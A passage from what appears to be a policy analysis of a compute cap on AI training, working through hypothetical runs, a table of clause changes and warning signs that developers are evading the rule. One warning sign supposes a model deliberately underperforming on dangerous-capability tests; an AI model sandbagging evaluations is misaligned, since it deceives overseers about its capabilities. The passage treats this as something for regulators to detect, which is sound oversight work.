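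Run B started 15 days before the cap date, when the cap was still secret, so its developer did nothing wrong. The run can still complete a cooldown under the cap (section 4), so it doesn't need an allowance and gets none. Run C's developer would do best to start again with a smaller model.

Run D completes all its planned reinforcement learning 15 days before the deadline. The inspector tests it six times, about every ten days. Its developer can also stop early, because clause 7 deducts only the extra FLOP the run actually uses.

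Once Runs A and D have ended, their developers can't train the finished models further, even to correct a fault, because both models are over the cap. A careful developer would reserve some of its allowance for repairs until the deadline. The rule makes no provision for repairs after that, and a real law would probably need to allow a small, separately approved amount of compute for safety fixes.

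### Changing one clause at a time

The next table shows each run's final total when one number in the rule changes. A dash means that nothing changes for that run.

| Change | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rule as drafted) | 2.1×10^27 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 1.5×10^27 |
| Cutoff date on the cap date | – | 1.5×10^27 | – | – |
| Cutoff date 60 days before the cap date | 1.6×10^27, no cooldown | – | – | – |
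| Threshold of 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – | – |
| Threshold of 8×10^26 FLOP | – | – | – | 10^27 |
| Allowance of 2×10^26 FLOP | 1.8×10^27 | – | – | 1.2×10^27 |
| Allowance of 10^27 FLOP | 2.5×10^27 | – | – | – |

The cutoff date matters most for Runs A and B. A later date lets Run B's developer have a model 50% larger than the cap allows. If the date is earlier, Run A had not begun by the cutoff, so its developer is left with an unfinished checkpoint.

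Lowering the threshold has no effect here, because the early cutoff already excludes the runs that a lower one would let in. But if the cutoff were the cap date and the threshold were 10^24 FLOP, Run C would qualify to finish a 1.5×10^27 FLOP model after about 43 minutes of training. Raising the threshold to 8×10^26 FLOP excludes Run D and keeps Run A, which is an odd result if the aim is to limit the size of models.

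With the smaller allowance, Run A still gets a cooldown of 11% but no post-training, and Run D gets half its reinforcement learning. The larger allowance helps only Run A, and only until that run reaches the ceiling in clause 3. Run D doesn't benefit because its plan ends at 1.5×10^27.

Giving notice could replace the allowance for Run A. With ten days' warning, its developer could complete a 20% cooldown before the cap date and have a finished model at 1.6×10^27 FLOP, with no inspectors, exemption or extra compute. A new run at the same pace would reach only 3.3×10^26 FLOP in those ten days, well below the cap. Run D would gain very little, because it uses 10^26 FLOP in ten days. A government that cares mainly about runs like A might therefore do better with a short notice period than with clauses 2 to 8, provided it can keep the cap secret until it gives notice.

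### Signs that the rule is failing

The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to check how companies use their compute, if the penalties are harsh. An inspector should certainly talk to the staff, but many failures would also show up in the records:

- Several runs have totals just above 10^26 FLOP on the cutoff date. This suggests that developers knew the date, or changed their records afterwards.
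- The chips have worked more hours than the declared jobs explain, or a building that is supposed to serve customers shows the current pattern of training.
- Loss falls suddenly without a cooldown, or the parameters move further between two saved states than the training steps can account for. The developer may have spliced in another model.
- Loss keeps falling while scores on tests for dangerous capabilities stay flat. The model may be underperforming on purpose.
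- The developer reports a long series of small approved changes that together amount to a new design.
- Excused delays use up nearly all of the 90 days, especially if the developer's other projects had no such trouble.
- Overruns gather just below 2.5×10^25 FLOP, which would mean that developers treat the fine as a price.
- A product performs better than the lodged checkpoint it supposedly came from.

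If the regulator later lowers the cap, it should also compare how many runs qualify at each cap. Suppose two runs qualify at the first cap and nine at the second, although the industry starts no more large runs than before. Developers would then have learned to keep a run above the threshold at all times, and the regulator would need an earlier cutoff date or a smaller allowance before lowering the cap again.
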